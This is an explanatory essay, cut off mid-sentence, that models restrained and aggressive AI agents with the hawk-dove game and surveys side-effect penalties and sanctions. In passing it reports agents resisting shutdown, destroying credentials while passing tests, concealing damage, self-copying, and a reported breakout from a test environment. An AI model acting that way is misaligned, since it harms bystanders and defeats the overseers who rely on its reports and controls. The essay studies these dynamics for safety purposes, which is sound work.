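# When policing and punishment make low-impact AI agents evolutionarily stable

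## Low-impact agents and the hawk-dove game

A low-impact AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, through software tools or a robot body, while avoiding large side effects on its surroundings, including other agents and people. Examples are a coding agent that deletes only the files its task requires and a kitchen robot that leaves some milk for the next cook. A high-impact agent takes or damages things whenever doing so serves its task. Restraint can take time and resources. If developers and users keep copying the agents that bring in more, aggressive agents can displace restrained ones, even if nobody intends it.

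Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they asked why animals of the same species so often settle contests without serious injury, even though a more violent individual would seem to win. Evolutionary game theory grew out of that question. In its simplest model of conflict, the hawk-dove game, a population whose members always yield to fighters cannot keep fighters out. Monitoring, penalties and exclusion are ways to change the payoffs so that such a population can resist them. The changes required depend on how the game runs without these measures and on what "impact" means for an AI agent.

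### Measuring impact

A designer can reward a robot for carrying a box across a room, but cannot list everything the robot should leave intact on the way. In the late 2010s researchers therefore looked for one general penalty on disturbance that could stand in for the list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's reward at each step as

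$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after the agent's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state, $d$ is the distance between the two states, and $\beta$ is a weight the designer picks. The most useful versions of $d$ measure how much the action changes what the agent could still achieve afterwards, compared with doing nothing.

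Suppose the designer picks ten other goals at random and scores each from 0 to 1 by how well the robot could still achieve it. Breaking a vase takes two of the ten from 1 to 0, an average change of 0.2. With a weight of 0.5, the penalty is 0.1. If the short cut through the vase saves time worth only 0.05, the robot walks round it. Now suppose the robot's task is to make an omelette, worth 1, and breaking the eggs also spoils two goals in ten. The penalty is again 0.1, so the robot cooks. With a weight of 6, the penalty would be 1.2, more than the omelette is worth, and the robot would not cook. The vase and omelette examples are from Krakovna and colleagues, but the numbers are illustrative.

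"Compared with doing nothing" needs a careful definition, because the choice of baseline can give an agent bad incentives. In one of the small grid worlds that Krakovna and colleagues built, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, eaten sushi counts as damage, so the agent has a reason to snatch the dish away. If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for lifting a vase off a belt will afterwards put it back to be smashed, because the vase breaks in that world. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step fixes both problems, provided both branches are run forward so that delayed damage counts.

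Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed the best-known penalty of this family, attainable utility preservation (AUP):

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the value the agent could obtain on the auxiliary goal $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The action $\varnothing$ is doing nothing, and $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$. The auxiliary goals can be random, and five were enough in the paper's toy worlds, presumably because a smashed or wedged object interferes with many goals at once.

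Krakovna and colleagues' own measure, relative reachability, penalizes only lost options. AUP also penalizes gained options, which matters when an agent hides from engineers who want to switch it off. Hiding leaves the agent with more options than shutdown would, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it. A version of AUP that learned by trial and error still failed the off-switch test, since its one-step comparison missed most of the delayed effect. The difference between the measures also matters when agents compete. An agent that seizes a resource from a rival gains options, so AUP should penalize the seizure somewhat even though its formula doesn't include the rival. Relative reachability might not penalize the seizure if it is calculated from the agent's own options.

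Both measures are based on what the agent itself can do. *Be Considerate* (2021) objected that side effects are only a proxy for harm to others. It had the learning agent consider the future welfare and agency of others acting in the environment, with an adjustable parameter that ranges from self-centred to selfless. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) illustrates the idea with a robot chef in a student dormitory that cleans up after cooking and doesn't finish the milk.

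Nearly all of that older work used grid worlds, and formal work has continued since. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures an AI assistant's side effects on a bystander acting in the same environment by how much empowerment (roughly, control over what happens next) the bystander loses. Most earlier work had looked at broken or unreachable objects. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts AUP to an agent that is unsure what state the world is in, and ranks it above the task, so the agent maximises task reward only among the actions that do best on the higher-ranked values. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes basing the agent's decisions entirely on measures of human power instead of a task reward. The do-nothing baseline has persisted through much of this work, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026)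 still describes the side-effects literature as typically penalising departures from it.

Most new work on agents built on language models measures side effects without penalising them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 simulated office tasks and recorded every change the user had not authorised. Such changes occurred in 15.2 percent of runs. Some of the tasks contain deliberate traps, so the figure is a poor guide to the rate in an ordinary office, but it does show that current models are not restrained by default. *ClashBench* (2026) comes closest to a contest. It gives a coding agent a harmless task that conflicts with a program already running on the machine, and tests whether the agent disrupts that program to complete the task.

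### What restraint costs

By definition, a perfect optimiser of task reward alone collects at least as much of that reward as a perfect optimiser of task reward minus a penalty, and strictly more whenever the best route does damage. The evidence is less clear for trained agents, which are not perfect optimisers.

SafeLife is a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which cells live or die according to the number of their living neighbours. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. The reward ignores green patterns, which represent things the agent should leave alone. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) describes agents trained on the reward alone as "performant but not safe". In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents with AUP on four SafeLife tasks. On the task where restraint reduced performance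 most, the AUP agent caused 63 percent as many side effects as the reward-only agent, but it earned less reward and took about 780 steps per episode, compared with 472 for the reward-only agent. On a task with randomly spawning cells, it earned 111 percent of the reward-only agent's reward, with 39 percent of the side effects and 67 percent of the steps. It matched the reward-only agent on one of the other two tasks and beat it on the other.

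So restraint does not always lower an agent's performance. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to act as a hint that sped up learning, and they grant that avoiding side effects may well lower the performance of optimal policies. That concession matters more as agents improve, because a better-trained agent gains less from a lucky hint and is better able to spot the destructive shortcut. Performance also depends on the penalty's weight. In the SafeLife experiments, an agent with a high enough weight stopped moving. In the earlier grid worlds, an agent with a weight $\lambda$ above 1 never finished its task, because finishing closed off every auxiliary goal and so earned a negative reward of $1-\lambda$. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the same trade-off more generally, noting that limiting what a system can do lowers both the risk from a badly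 specified goal and the value the system can produce.

Whether the market penalises agents for side effects depends on how people grade them. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 12.8 percent of the runs that reached the user's goal made unauthorised changes, only slightly below the 15.2 percent for all runs, so selecting agents by task success would do little to weed out careless ones. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives the extreme case of a run that destroys production credentials but passes all the standard coding tests because it completed the requested task. Success-only grading also gives an agent no credit for taking a detour round the vase, and the detour makes it slower. Other graders check for harm as well. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) pairs each task's ordinary correctness test with an executable test for harm, which identifies runs that succeed but do damage. The automatic grader in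 *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) makes a separate pass over each run to look for side effects such as unrequested items in a shopping cart, and nearly always counts them as failure.

All these disadvantages of restraint apply to an agent working alone. In a contest with another agent, a restrained agent also loses whatever it yields to its rival, and the hawk-dove game models this loss.

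### Fitness, invasion and stability

In biology, a type's fitness is its reproductive success. For AI agents, fitness here means the rate at which people or other agents copy, redeploy or imitate a type, relative to other types. Selection among AI agents is an assumption of the model, and whether it happens in any serious sense is a separate question. A type invades if its share of the population starts very small and grows.

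The standard rule for how shares change is the replicator equation. If $x_i$ is the share of type $i$, $f_i$ its fitness and $\phi$ the average fitness of the population, then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i\,(f_i-\phi).$$

A type's share of the population grows when its fitness is above average, at a rate proportional to the difference. Fitness is a type's average payoff from meeting other members of the population at random, so it changes as the mix of types changes. A type with a share of zero stays at zero because the equation doesn't introduce new types.

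An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is one that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. Maynard Smith and Price introduced the idea in 1973. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, derive the exact condition in a few lines. Write $E(s,t)$ for the payoff to strategy $s$ when it meets strategy $t$. Let a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the population play $s$ and a small share $\varepsilon$ play a mutant strategy $t$. The incumbent earns more than the mutant if

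$$(1-\varepsilon)\,[E(s,s)-E(t,s)]+\varepsilon\,[E(s,t)-E(t,t)]>0.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is tiny the first bracket decides the matter, unless it is exactly zero, in which case the second one does. Hence the two-part test. Strategy $s$ is an ESS if, for every other strategy $t$,

1. $E(s,s)>E(t,s)$, or
2. $E(s,s)=E(t,s)$ and $E(s,t)>E(t,t)$.

In words, the mutant must do worse against incumbents than incumbents do against each other. If it does equally well, incumbents must do better against the mutant than mutants do against each other.

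The test covers only rare mutants. Szabó and Fáth point out that an ESS generally has an invasion barrier, a critical share above which the mutants may take over. This barrier usually matters little for animals, because a mutation starts with one individual. But if a company releases an aggressive agent to millions of customers in a week, the agent is not rare even at the start.

### The game without enforcement

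Two agents meet over a resource worth $V$. Each plays one of two strategies. A hawk fights for the resource. A dove shares it with another dove and yields to a hawk. When two hawks meet they fight, each wins half the time, and the loser pays a cost $C$. The payoffs to the agent named on the left are:

| | meets a hawk | meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **hawk** | $(V-C)/2$ | $V$ |
| **dove** | $0$ | $V/2$ |

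In the terms used above, doves are the restrained agents and hawks the aggressive ones. The resource might be a block of computing time, a customer's order or write access to a shared file. (The early literature also had conditional fighters, such as the retaliator, which behaves as a dove until another agent attacks it.)

Dove is never an ESS. In a population of doves, each earns $V/2$ per encounter, while a single hawk among them earns $V$. Since $V$ is positive, $E(\text{hawk},\text{dove})>E(\text{dove},\text{dove})$, and dove fails the first part of the test. The cost of fighting, however high, doesn't change this, because a lone hawk meets only doves, which don't fight back.

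Hawk is an ESS when $V$ is at least $C$. In a population of hawks, each hawk earns $(V-C)/2$ and a lone dove earns 0. If $V>C$, the hawks earn more than the dove, so hawk is an ESS by the first part of the test. If $V=C$, both earn 0 and the second part applies. Against a dove, a hawk earns $V$ while another dove earns only $V/2$, so hawk is still an ESS. If $V<C$, the hawks' average payoff is negative, so the lone dove earns more and hawk is not an ESS.

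That leaves the case $V<C$, in which neither pure strategy is stable. Let $x$ be the share of hawks. Then

$$f_H=x\,\frac{V-C}{2}+(1-x)V,\qquad f_D=(1-x)\,\frac{V}{2},$$

and the difference simplifies to

$$f_H-f_D=\frac{V-Cx}{2}.$$

With two types, the replicator equation becomes $dx/dt=x(1-x)(V-Cx)/2$, where $x$ is the share of hawks. This share rises when it is below $V/C$ and falls when it is above, so any population that starts with both types settles at $x=V/C$.

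An individual agent can also use $V/C$ as a strategy by playing hawk with that probability and dove otherwise. Every strategy earns the same against this agent, so the first part of the ESS test gives a tie. The second part compares how the incumbent and a mutant do against the mutant. If the mutant plays hawk with some other probability $p$, the incumbent earns $(V-pC)^2/(2C)$ more, which is always positive, so it passes the test. This strategy is the only ESS of the game when $V<C$.

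With $V=4$ and $C=10$, everyone in an all-dove population averages 2. The first hawk earns 4, twice as much as its neighbours, and hawks spread until they make up 40 percent of the population. At that point a hawk averages $0.4\times(-3)+0.6\times 4=1.2$ and a dove averages $0.6\times 2=1.2$, so neither type has an advantage. Both earn 40 percent less than doves did before the hawks arrived.

The missing 0.8 is lost in fights between hawks. Every encounter gives the full value $V$ to one agent or the other, and the cost $C$ is incurred only when two hawks meet, which happens in a share $x^2$ of encounters. The average payoff per agent is therefore $(V-Cx^2)/2$, here $(4-10\times 0.16)/2=1.2$. Selection brings the population to the balance point, where this average equals $V/2-V^2/2C$. That is always less than the $V/2$ of an all-dove population, so every agent would be better off if they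 all switched to dove together.

Karev (2018), in *Evolutionary games*, gives a compact way to see how the cases relate. For any game with two strategies, the direction of change depends on only two numbers. For this game they are

$$A=E(\text{dove},\text{dove})-E(\text{hawk},\text{dove})=-\frac{V}{2},$$
$$B=E(\text{hawk},\text{hawk})-E(\text{dove},\text{hawk})=\frac{V-C}{2}.$$

$A$ is a dove's payoff advantage over a hawk when both face doves, and $B$ is a hawk's advantage over a dove when both face hawks. When both are negative, each type does better where it is rare, so the two coexist. When $A$ is negative and $B$ is positive, hawks take over and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does better by fighting, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if neither fought. Restraint is stable only if $A$ is positive. In the unpoliced game, $A$ is $-V/2$ regardless of the cost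 of fighting, so restraint cannot be stable there.

### Where the mapping to AI agents is loose

A dove is simpler than a low-impact agent because it always yields to fighters and shares with everyone else. An agent with an impact penalty weighs the disturbance against the reward, so it may well fight for a resource that matters enough to its task, just as it would break eggs to make an omelette. With a badly chosen baseline, it may even take someone else's food. Treating it as a dove is reasonable when the penalty is large relative to the value of the resource.

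The equation also assumes that successful strategies get copied. Developers do something like this when they build the next release on the weights or instructions that scored best. But agents that learn by reinforcement adjust to their own past rewards and need not know how others are doing. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) compare the two processes in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* and find that they can lead to different outcomes. In one model they review, two learning agents in a prisoner's dilemma come to cooperate if they give weight to past experience and future reward, whereas copying the strategy with the higher payoff would lead to mutual defection. Even among people, only about 62 percent of strategy choices in behavioural experiments fit imitation. The replicator equation is probably a fair guide to which products spread, but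 a poor guide to what a single agent learns as it works.

A hawk share of 40 percent can also mean either that 40 in every hundred agents always fight or that every agent fights 40 percent of the time. The replicator equation doesn't distinguish between the two. Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, studied how chance affects a finite population of pure hawks, pure doves and agents that mix at the stable rate. Either outcome can emerge, and the probability of ending with mixers alone stays below one however large the population is. But a single mixer has some chance of taking over a population of pure types, while the reverse is vanishingly unlikely, so they expect mixers to dominate in the long run. It may therefore be impossible to identify and remove an aggressive type, because every agent may fight some of the time.

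The weakest link in the mapping is the cost of losing. For an animal, $C$ is a wound or death. A software agent that loses a fight has its process killed or its files overwritten, and its operator can often restore it from a stored copy within minutes. What it loses is some work and some time. The model says what follows when $C$ shrinks, with $V$ held at 4:

| Cost of losing, $C$ | Share of hawks | Average payoff per agent | Encounters with at least one hawk |
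|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 1.8 | 19% |
| 10 | 40% | 1.2 | 64% |
| 5 | 80% | 0.4 | 96% |
| 4 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 1.5 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 1.95 | 100% |

The hawk share rises as $C$ falls, and every agent is a hawk once $C$ reaches $V$. Payoffs are lowest at that point. They recover as $C$ falls further, and at $C=0.1$ an all-hawk population earns almost as much as the doves did. Agents that recover quickly from fights therefore gain little from peace, even collectively. In *ClashBench*, $C$ may be close to zero from the start, because the incumbent is an ordinary program that does not fight back.

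The payoff table includes only the two agents that meet, so it leaves out harm to people. Suppose that every time an agent plays hawk, it does damage worth $h$ to someone outside the contest, such as a customer whose records vanish or a hospital whose server goes down. With $V=4$ and $C=10$ there are on average 0.8 hawks per encounter, so if $h$ is 5, outsiders lose 4 per encounter, as much as the resource is worth. The hawk share would stay at 40 percent even if $h$ were 500, because it depends on $f_H-f_D=(V-Cx)/2$, which doesn't include $h$. Only the injuries hawks do each other limit their share, and if $C \le V$, hawks take over the whole population.

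People react when agents harm them by cancelling subscriptions, complaining, suing or shutting the agents down. A user whose own credentials an agent has destroyed will probably not deploy that agent again. The harm then lowers the agent's fitness, but only because someone traced it to that agent and acted on it, which is already a simple form of enforcement. Third parties are less able to do this, since they did not choose the agent and may not know which one did the damage. If they respond by trusting all AI agents less, hawks and doves lose equally. Karev notes that a change in fitness common to every type alters the size of the population but not the share of each type. General distrust could therefore reduce the number of agents while leaving the share of hawks at 40 percent.

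## Whether AI agents evolve, and what a penalty has to reach

The hawk-dove model assumes that agents with higher payoffs leave more copies. If that is false of AI agents, aggressive ones won't displace restrained ones this way, and there will be no such spread for a penalty to slow. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have argued about this assumption since 2023. They agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest, but they still disagree about who controls the copying. Who controls it also determines which penalties can work.

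### Competition or domestication

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and different variants spread at different rates. AI agents plausibly meet all three. Companies build many kinds of agents and base new ones on old ones, and customers adopt some more than others. Agents don't have to reproduce by themselves, because a firm that imitates a rival's product passes on that product's traits.

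Hendrycks argues that selection favors selfish agents by comparing agents under looser and stricter constraints. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, or one that will risk getting caught when the profit exceeds the fine. The less constrained agent may rarely use its extra options, but it does better whenever they help, and firms that want to keep up will copy it. "Selfish" here describes behavior and implies no motive. Lions that kill their rivals' cubs leave more offspring without intending to. Likewise, an agent that is hard to switch off stays in use longer than one that is easy to stop.

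If more damaging agents gained users faster than less damaging ones of similar price and skill, that would strongly support Hendrycks's argument. The office-task tests described earlier suggest that selection on task success alone doesn't favour either type of agent by much, but they compared runs rather than products competing for customers.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 philosophy paper, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that little follows from this. Dog breeding meets them too, and many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. So the outcome depends on who does the selecting, and at present people decide which AI systems to develop, approve and release. GPT-5 did not emerge from GPT-4 competing in the wild. If developers, customers and regulators all dislike destructive products,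 a selfish system should be at a disadvantage even in a ruthless market. Their main precedent is aviation, where airlines compete on their safety records. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Breeders produced fighting dogs, and an army that selects AI systems for lethality controls their reproduction just as fully. They also grant that AI can fail in far more ways than a reactor can and that engineers understand it less well, but they reply that breeders worked for millennia without understanding inheritance, even if a potato variety occasionally turned poisonous.

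The aviation comparison is weaker for side effects than for safety in general. Passengers choose their airline and can die in a crash, so they have a strong reason to punish a careless airline, but the people an AI agent harms often did not choose it. Boudry and Friederich would have evidence for their view if damage rates fell from one release to the next while products with bad records lost customers. Those rates would have to come from tests the developers had not trained against, since an agent could learn to look docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent hiding selfish aims must already have them, so deception cannot explain where the aims came from. That seems right, but it is less reassuring about an agent that turns out aggressive through a bad training run and then passes inspection.

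### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS. Its abstract distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and control erodes. One of their ecosystem examples is Tierra, a contained digital world whose programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs evolved there, followed by others that exploited those parasites.

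They object to the comparison with domestic animals mainly because AI is selected for a different kind of trait. Farmers bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, neither of which helps an animal escape. Developers select AI systems for cognitive capacity, and human control depends on humans having more of it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any imperfect control over reproduction selects for traits that evade it. The three authors also doubt that anyone controls the breeding. Anybody can copy and alter a model whose weights are public. Even if the original firm selects for docility, a platform that later adapts the model may select for engagement, and an attacker may select for getting past filters.

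In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answered both points. Chess programs have surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. Many breeders with different tastes are still breeders. Medieval farmers had no central programme, yet nobody would call their crops wild. The PNAS paper treats the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. That system picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result on coding benchmarks. Boudry counts this as breeding too, because humans chose the benchmarks.

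The chess example proves little, because a chess program can only play chess, while a coding agent may hold credentials to a company's servers. Boudry is more convincing about the many breeders, but calling the process breeding rather than blind selection makes less difference for restrained agents than he implies. A breeder who sees only finished tasks, and never the damage done to strangers, will copy aggressive agents as reliably as blind selection would.

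Boudry first made his case to a general audience in May 2026, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). PNAS then published a condensed version as a commentary, alongside *Reply to Boudry* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), who argue that breeding itself can go wrong. People can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures, and making a system more useful tends to make it less controllable. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other machines to do so. They grant that evolution did not produce this ability but say that it makes an ecosystem possible. They would regulate before the evidence is conclusive where the possible damage includes the collapse of human society.

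Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objected that such precaution ignores the benefits it gives up, as with nuclear energy and genetically modified crops. He added that breeders have always judged by outward traits. They have, but a rare defect in a dog harms one household, whereas a model that fails once in a million tasks may fail every day if enough copies are running.

Boudry also argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. This seems too strong. If customers renew an agent that conceals the files it destroyed and replace one that reports the loss, concealment helps an agent spread, whether or not the agent wants anything. If later versions inherit the habit, the customers' choices create the feedback loop that Boudry finds missing.

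Evidence for an ecosystem would be copies that persist without anyone choosing to run them, and inherited differences that explain which copies persist. Self-copying alone is not enough, so Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses, which replicate without mutating, as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution. Commenters under Boudry's essay cited the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an escape would count as evolution only if some copies left more successors because of an inherited trait. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026) asked for measurable thresholds between the two scenarios and for assessments that cover both the model and the system around it.

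All the parties accept that self-copying agents competing without supervision would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing them. The distinction between breeders and ecosystems also matters for enforcement, because a penalty can change a breeder's decision about which agents to copy. In an ecosystem nobody makes that decision, so there is no operator to fine, and enforcers have to remove copies faster than new ones appear. Commercial agents have operators, so most of them fit the breeder case, with many breeders.

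### What successors inherit

An AI agent gets its traits from several sources that can be passed on separately, unlike a puppy, which gets its genes from two parents. One source is the weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. An operator can copy them exactly or retrain them. Another is the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany a model, which an operator can move to a different model. A developer may also write a constitution, a statement of principles, and use it to train one model after another.

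Agents that share files of notes and working methods pass on what they learned while working, a kind of inheritance largely unavailable to animals. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives this as one reason AI systems could evolve faster than organisms. Hendrycks points out that even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse the architectures, data and training environments that worked before. Cadotte's *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) lists weights, code, instructions and persistent working state among the things successors can inherit.

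A lineage is the chain of copies and successors that inherit an agent's weights, instructions or methods. One agent can belong to several lineages. Suppose a coding agent finds that its jobs finish sooner if it kills other teams' processes, and it writes the trick into a shared file. The next month its operator replaces it with a rival company's model, which reads the file and uses the same trick, even though it inherited none of the old agent's weights.

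Biologists call the passing of traits between unrelated individuals horizontal transmission. Boudry and Friederich expect a lot of it in AI because companies borrow freely from each other, and they take this mixing of lineages as a reason to think that natural selection will be weaker. But it can also make agents harder to police, because an aggressive method can spread from a lineage that enforcers have punished to one they have not.

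### Selection and transmission

George Price, who introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy with Maynard Smith, also found an equation that separates the spread of a trait from changes in the trait as it passes on. Give each agent $i$ a trait value $z_i$, such as the share of its contests in which it plays hawk. Let $w_i$ be its number of successors, and let $\Delta z_i$ be the average trait of those successors minus its own. Then the population's average trait changes by

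$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w_i,z_i)}{\bar w}+\frac{\operatorname{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)}{\bar w}.$$

The first term measures selection. Its covariance is positive when more aggressive agents leave more successors and negative when they leave fewer. The second term measures transmission, the average difference between parents and their successors, weighted by each parent's number of successors. Dividing by the average fitness $\bar w$ turns both into changes per successor. The equation is an identity that holds in any population, with or without genes, so it can't be used to predict anything without values for $w_i$ and $\Delta z_i$. The replicator equation leaves out the second term because it assumes perfect copies.

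A penalty on aggressive agents works through the selection term. Suppose a population is half hawks ($z=1$) and half doves ($z=0$), and each type would leave 1.2 successors on average without a penalty. If a penalty cuts the hawks' average to 0.8, the population's average fitness is 1 and the covariance between fitness and $z$ is $0.5\times 0.8-0.5=-0.1$. If copies are exact, the hawk share falls from 50 to 40 percent in one round.

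Now suppose that developers retrain each successor to finish tasks faster, and that this turns one in six of the doves' successors into hawks. The transmission term is $0.5\times1.2\times\tfrac16=+0.1$, which exactly cancels the selection term. The hawk share therefore stays at 50 percent every round, even though the penalty works as intended and hawks leave a third fewer successors than doves.

Raising the penalty lowers the hawk share only up to a point. If hawks leave 0.4 successors each, the hawk share after one round is 37.5 percent. If they leave none, every successor comes from a dove, and one in six of those is a hawk. More generally, when retraining turns a share $\mu$ of the doves' successors into hawks and no hawks' successors into doves, no penalty on the parents can bring the next round's hawk share below $\mu$. To go lower, developers have to change the retraining, for instance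 by grading runs for harm as well as success, or test successors and discard the aggressive ones before release.

### Which lineage a sanction reaches

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) sort sanctions for AI agents into penalties on reward or score, limits on capabilities, and limits on participation. They wrote about collusion, meaning unwanted cooperation between agents, but the same sanctions could apply to an agent that damages its surroundings.

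During training, a lower reward changes an agent's weights, and every later copy inherits the change, so the penalty works by transmission. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which pricing agents that learned by trial and error reliably settled into collusion. When the researchers penalised agents for pricing above the market average, collusion fell towards zero as the penalty increased. After deployment, a platform can lower an agent's trust score and send it less valuable work, but this doesn't change the weights. The lineage then shrinks only if whoever decides the number of copies takes the score or the lost income into account.

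Withdrawing tools, such as a credential or a communication channel, affects the copies that depend on the same account, but a copy under a new account regains them. Withdrawing access to shared memory can do more, because an agent that can't write to the common file can't pass its methods to agents of other lineages. Methods already in the file stay there until someone removes them.

Idowu and colleagues describe three grades of exclusion: confinement to low-value dealings under closer scrutiny, removal for a fixed period, and a permanent ban. Each applies only to what the platform can recognise as the same agent. If a platform bars Model A, the developer can change one percent of its parameters and return with Model A.1 and a clean record. Banning everything descended from Model A would prevent this, but would also shut out restrained agents built on the same weights.

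Deleting an agent may affect only the deleted copy, even though it sounds like the most severe penalty. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies each of agent A, which takes destructive shortcuts, and agent B, which does not. Every month it adjusts the number of copies of each agent in proportion to the jobs that agent completed. The shortcuts let A complete 5 percent more jobs than B, so A grows to 1,050 copies while B stays at 1,000. A's fitness is therefore 1.05 and B's is 1.

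The company then installs a monitor, which catches 100 copies of A doing damage over a month and immediately deletes each one. The company's scheduler replaces each deleted copy within a minute, using the same stored weights and instructions. A therefore loses at most 100 of the 43 million minutes that its copies work in a month. It still gets about 1,050 copies, and its fitness is still 1.05.

If the company instead deducts every deletion from A's allotment for the next month and gives the place to B, A ends up with 950 copies and B with 1,100. A's fitness is now 0.95 and B's is 1.10. The monitor and the deletions are the same as before, so the change comes entirely from the rule for replacing deleted copies. Dogs are a poor comparison here because a breeder who kills a vicious dog before it has puppies ends its contribution to the breed, whereas a deleted agent's weights are still in storage,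 so the company can replace the deleted copy.

A fine on the operator has the broadest effect, because the operator decides which agents to run and how to instruct them. The fine can change both terms of the Price equation if the operator runs fewer copies of the aggressive agent and also rewrites its instructions. But a different company that runs the same model pays nothing, and the fine affects the model's developer only if customers complain or leave.

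Whoever imposes a sanction must also identify the agent that did the damage. Idowu and colleagues regard this as the primary difficulty, because an outcome that emerges from many interacting agents is very hard to trace to one of them, let alone to particular weights or training episodes. Fining the wrong operator lowers the fitness of a lineage that didn't cause the damage.

### Deterrence and selection

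A penalty can also change what agents do without changing which ones people copy. An agent that expects the penalty may hold back to avoid it. This only works if the agent knows about the penalty and has some idea of its chance of being caught, and if the penalty would take away some of what it is trying to get. Hendrycks describes such an agent, which risks getting caught when fines don't exceed profits. A high enough fine would make it obey the law, at least where it expects to be caught.

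Selection requires no such foresight. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite that Hendrycks uses as an example, drives infected ants to the tops of grass blades, where grazing animals eat them. The fluke anticipates nothing, but if grazing animals stopped eating these ants, flukes that make ants climb would leave fewer offspring. A penalty works the same way on an agent that cannot anticipate it. Someone has to impose it repeatedly, it has to reduce how often penalized agents are copied, and successors have to inherit the traits that lead some agents to incur it and others not to.

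Whether the threat of deletion deters a language model depends on whether the model has a drive to preserve itself, which the two camps dispute. Boudry holds that language models have no such drive. If so, the prospect of deletion gives them no reason of their own to behave, although mentioning penalties in their instructions might still change what they do. If they do have this drive, deletion can deter them, but the same drive also gives them a reason to hide the damage they cause and to resist being switched off.

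The people who run agents can anticipate penalties. Pan Am's bankruptcy removed one airline from the market, which is selection. An airline that tightened its security to avoid the same fate was responding to deterrence. Similarly, a fine can put a careless operator out of business or persuade its competitors to change their agents' instructions before they are fined.

The two effects can look identical while enforcement lasts. Suppose hawks make up 40 percent of a population and a penalty deters all of them, so no fights occur. In the Price equation, $z$ has dropped to zero if it measures conduct, but it hasn't changed if it measures the disposition to fight whenever fighting is advantageous. The hawks still have that disposition, so 40 percent of the agents go back to fighting as soon as monitoring stops.

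If penalties have instead reduced hawks to one in a thousand by selection, hawks would take longer to become common again. With agent A's 5 percent advantage per round of copying, they would need about 140 rounds to reach half the population, which is nearly twelve years at one round a month. A mass release could bring them back sooner.

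## Penalties imposed by humans: how likely and how large they must be

A penalty that reaches the people who decide how many copies to run must still be large enough to change their decision. The hawk-dove game gives the exact size needed under the simplest kind of enforcement, in which a regulator, a platform or an operator catches a fixed fraction of hawkish acts. Real inspectors also punish the wrong agents, run out of time and respond to their own incentives, which changes the penalty needed. The numbers in the hawk-dove examples below are illustrations, not estimates for real agents.

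### The expected penalty

Let $p$ be the probability that enforcers detect and punish an agent for playing hawk, and let $F$ be the fitness the agent then loses. On average a hawk loses $pF$ per encounter, whoever it meets:

| | meets a hawk | meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **hawk** | $(V-C)/2-pF$ | $V-pF$ |
| **dove** | $0$ | $V/2$ |

The hawks' advantage over doves falls by the same amount:

$$f_H-f_D=\frac{V-Cx}{2}-pF.$$

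This is zero when the hawk share is

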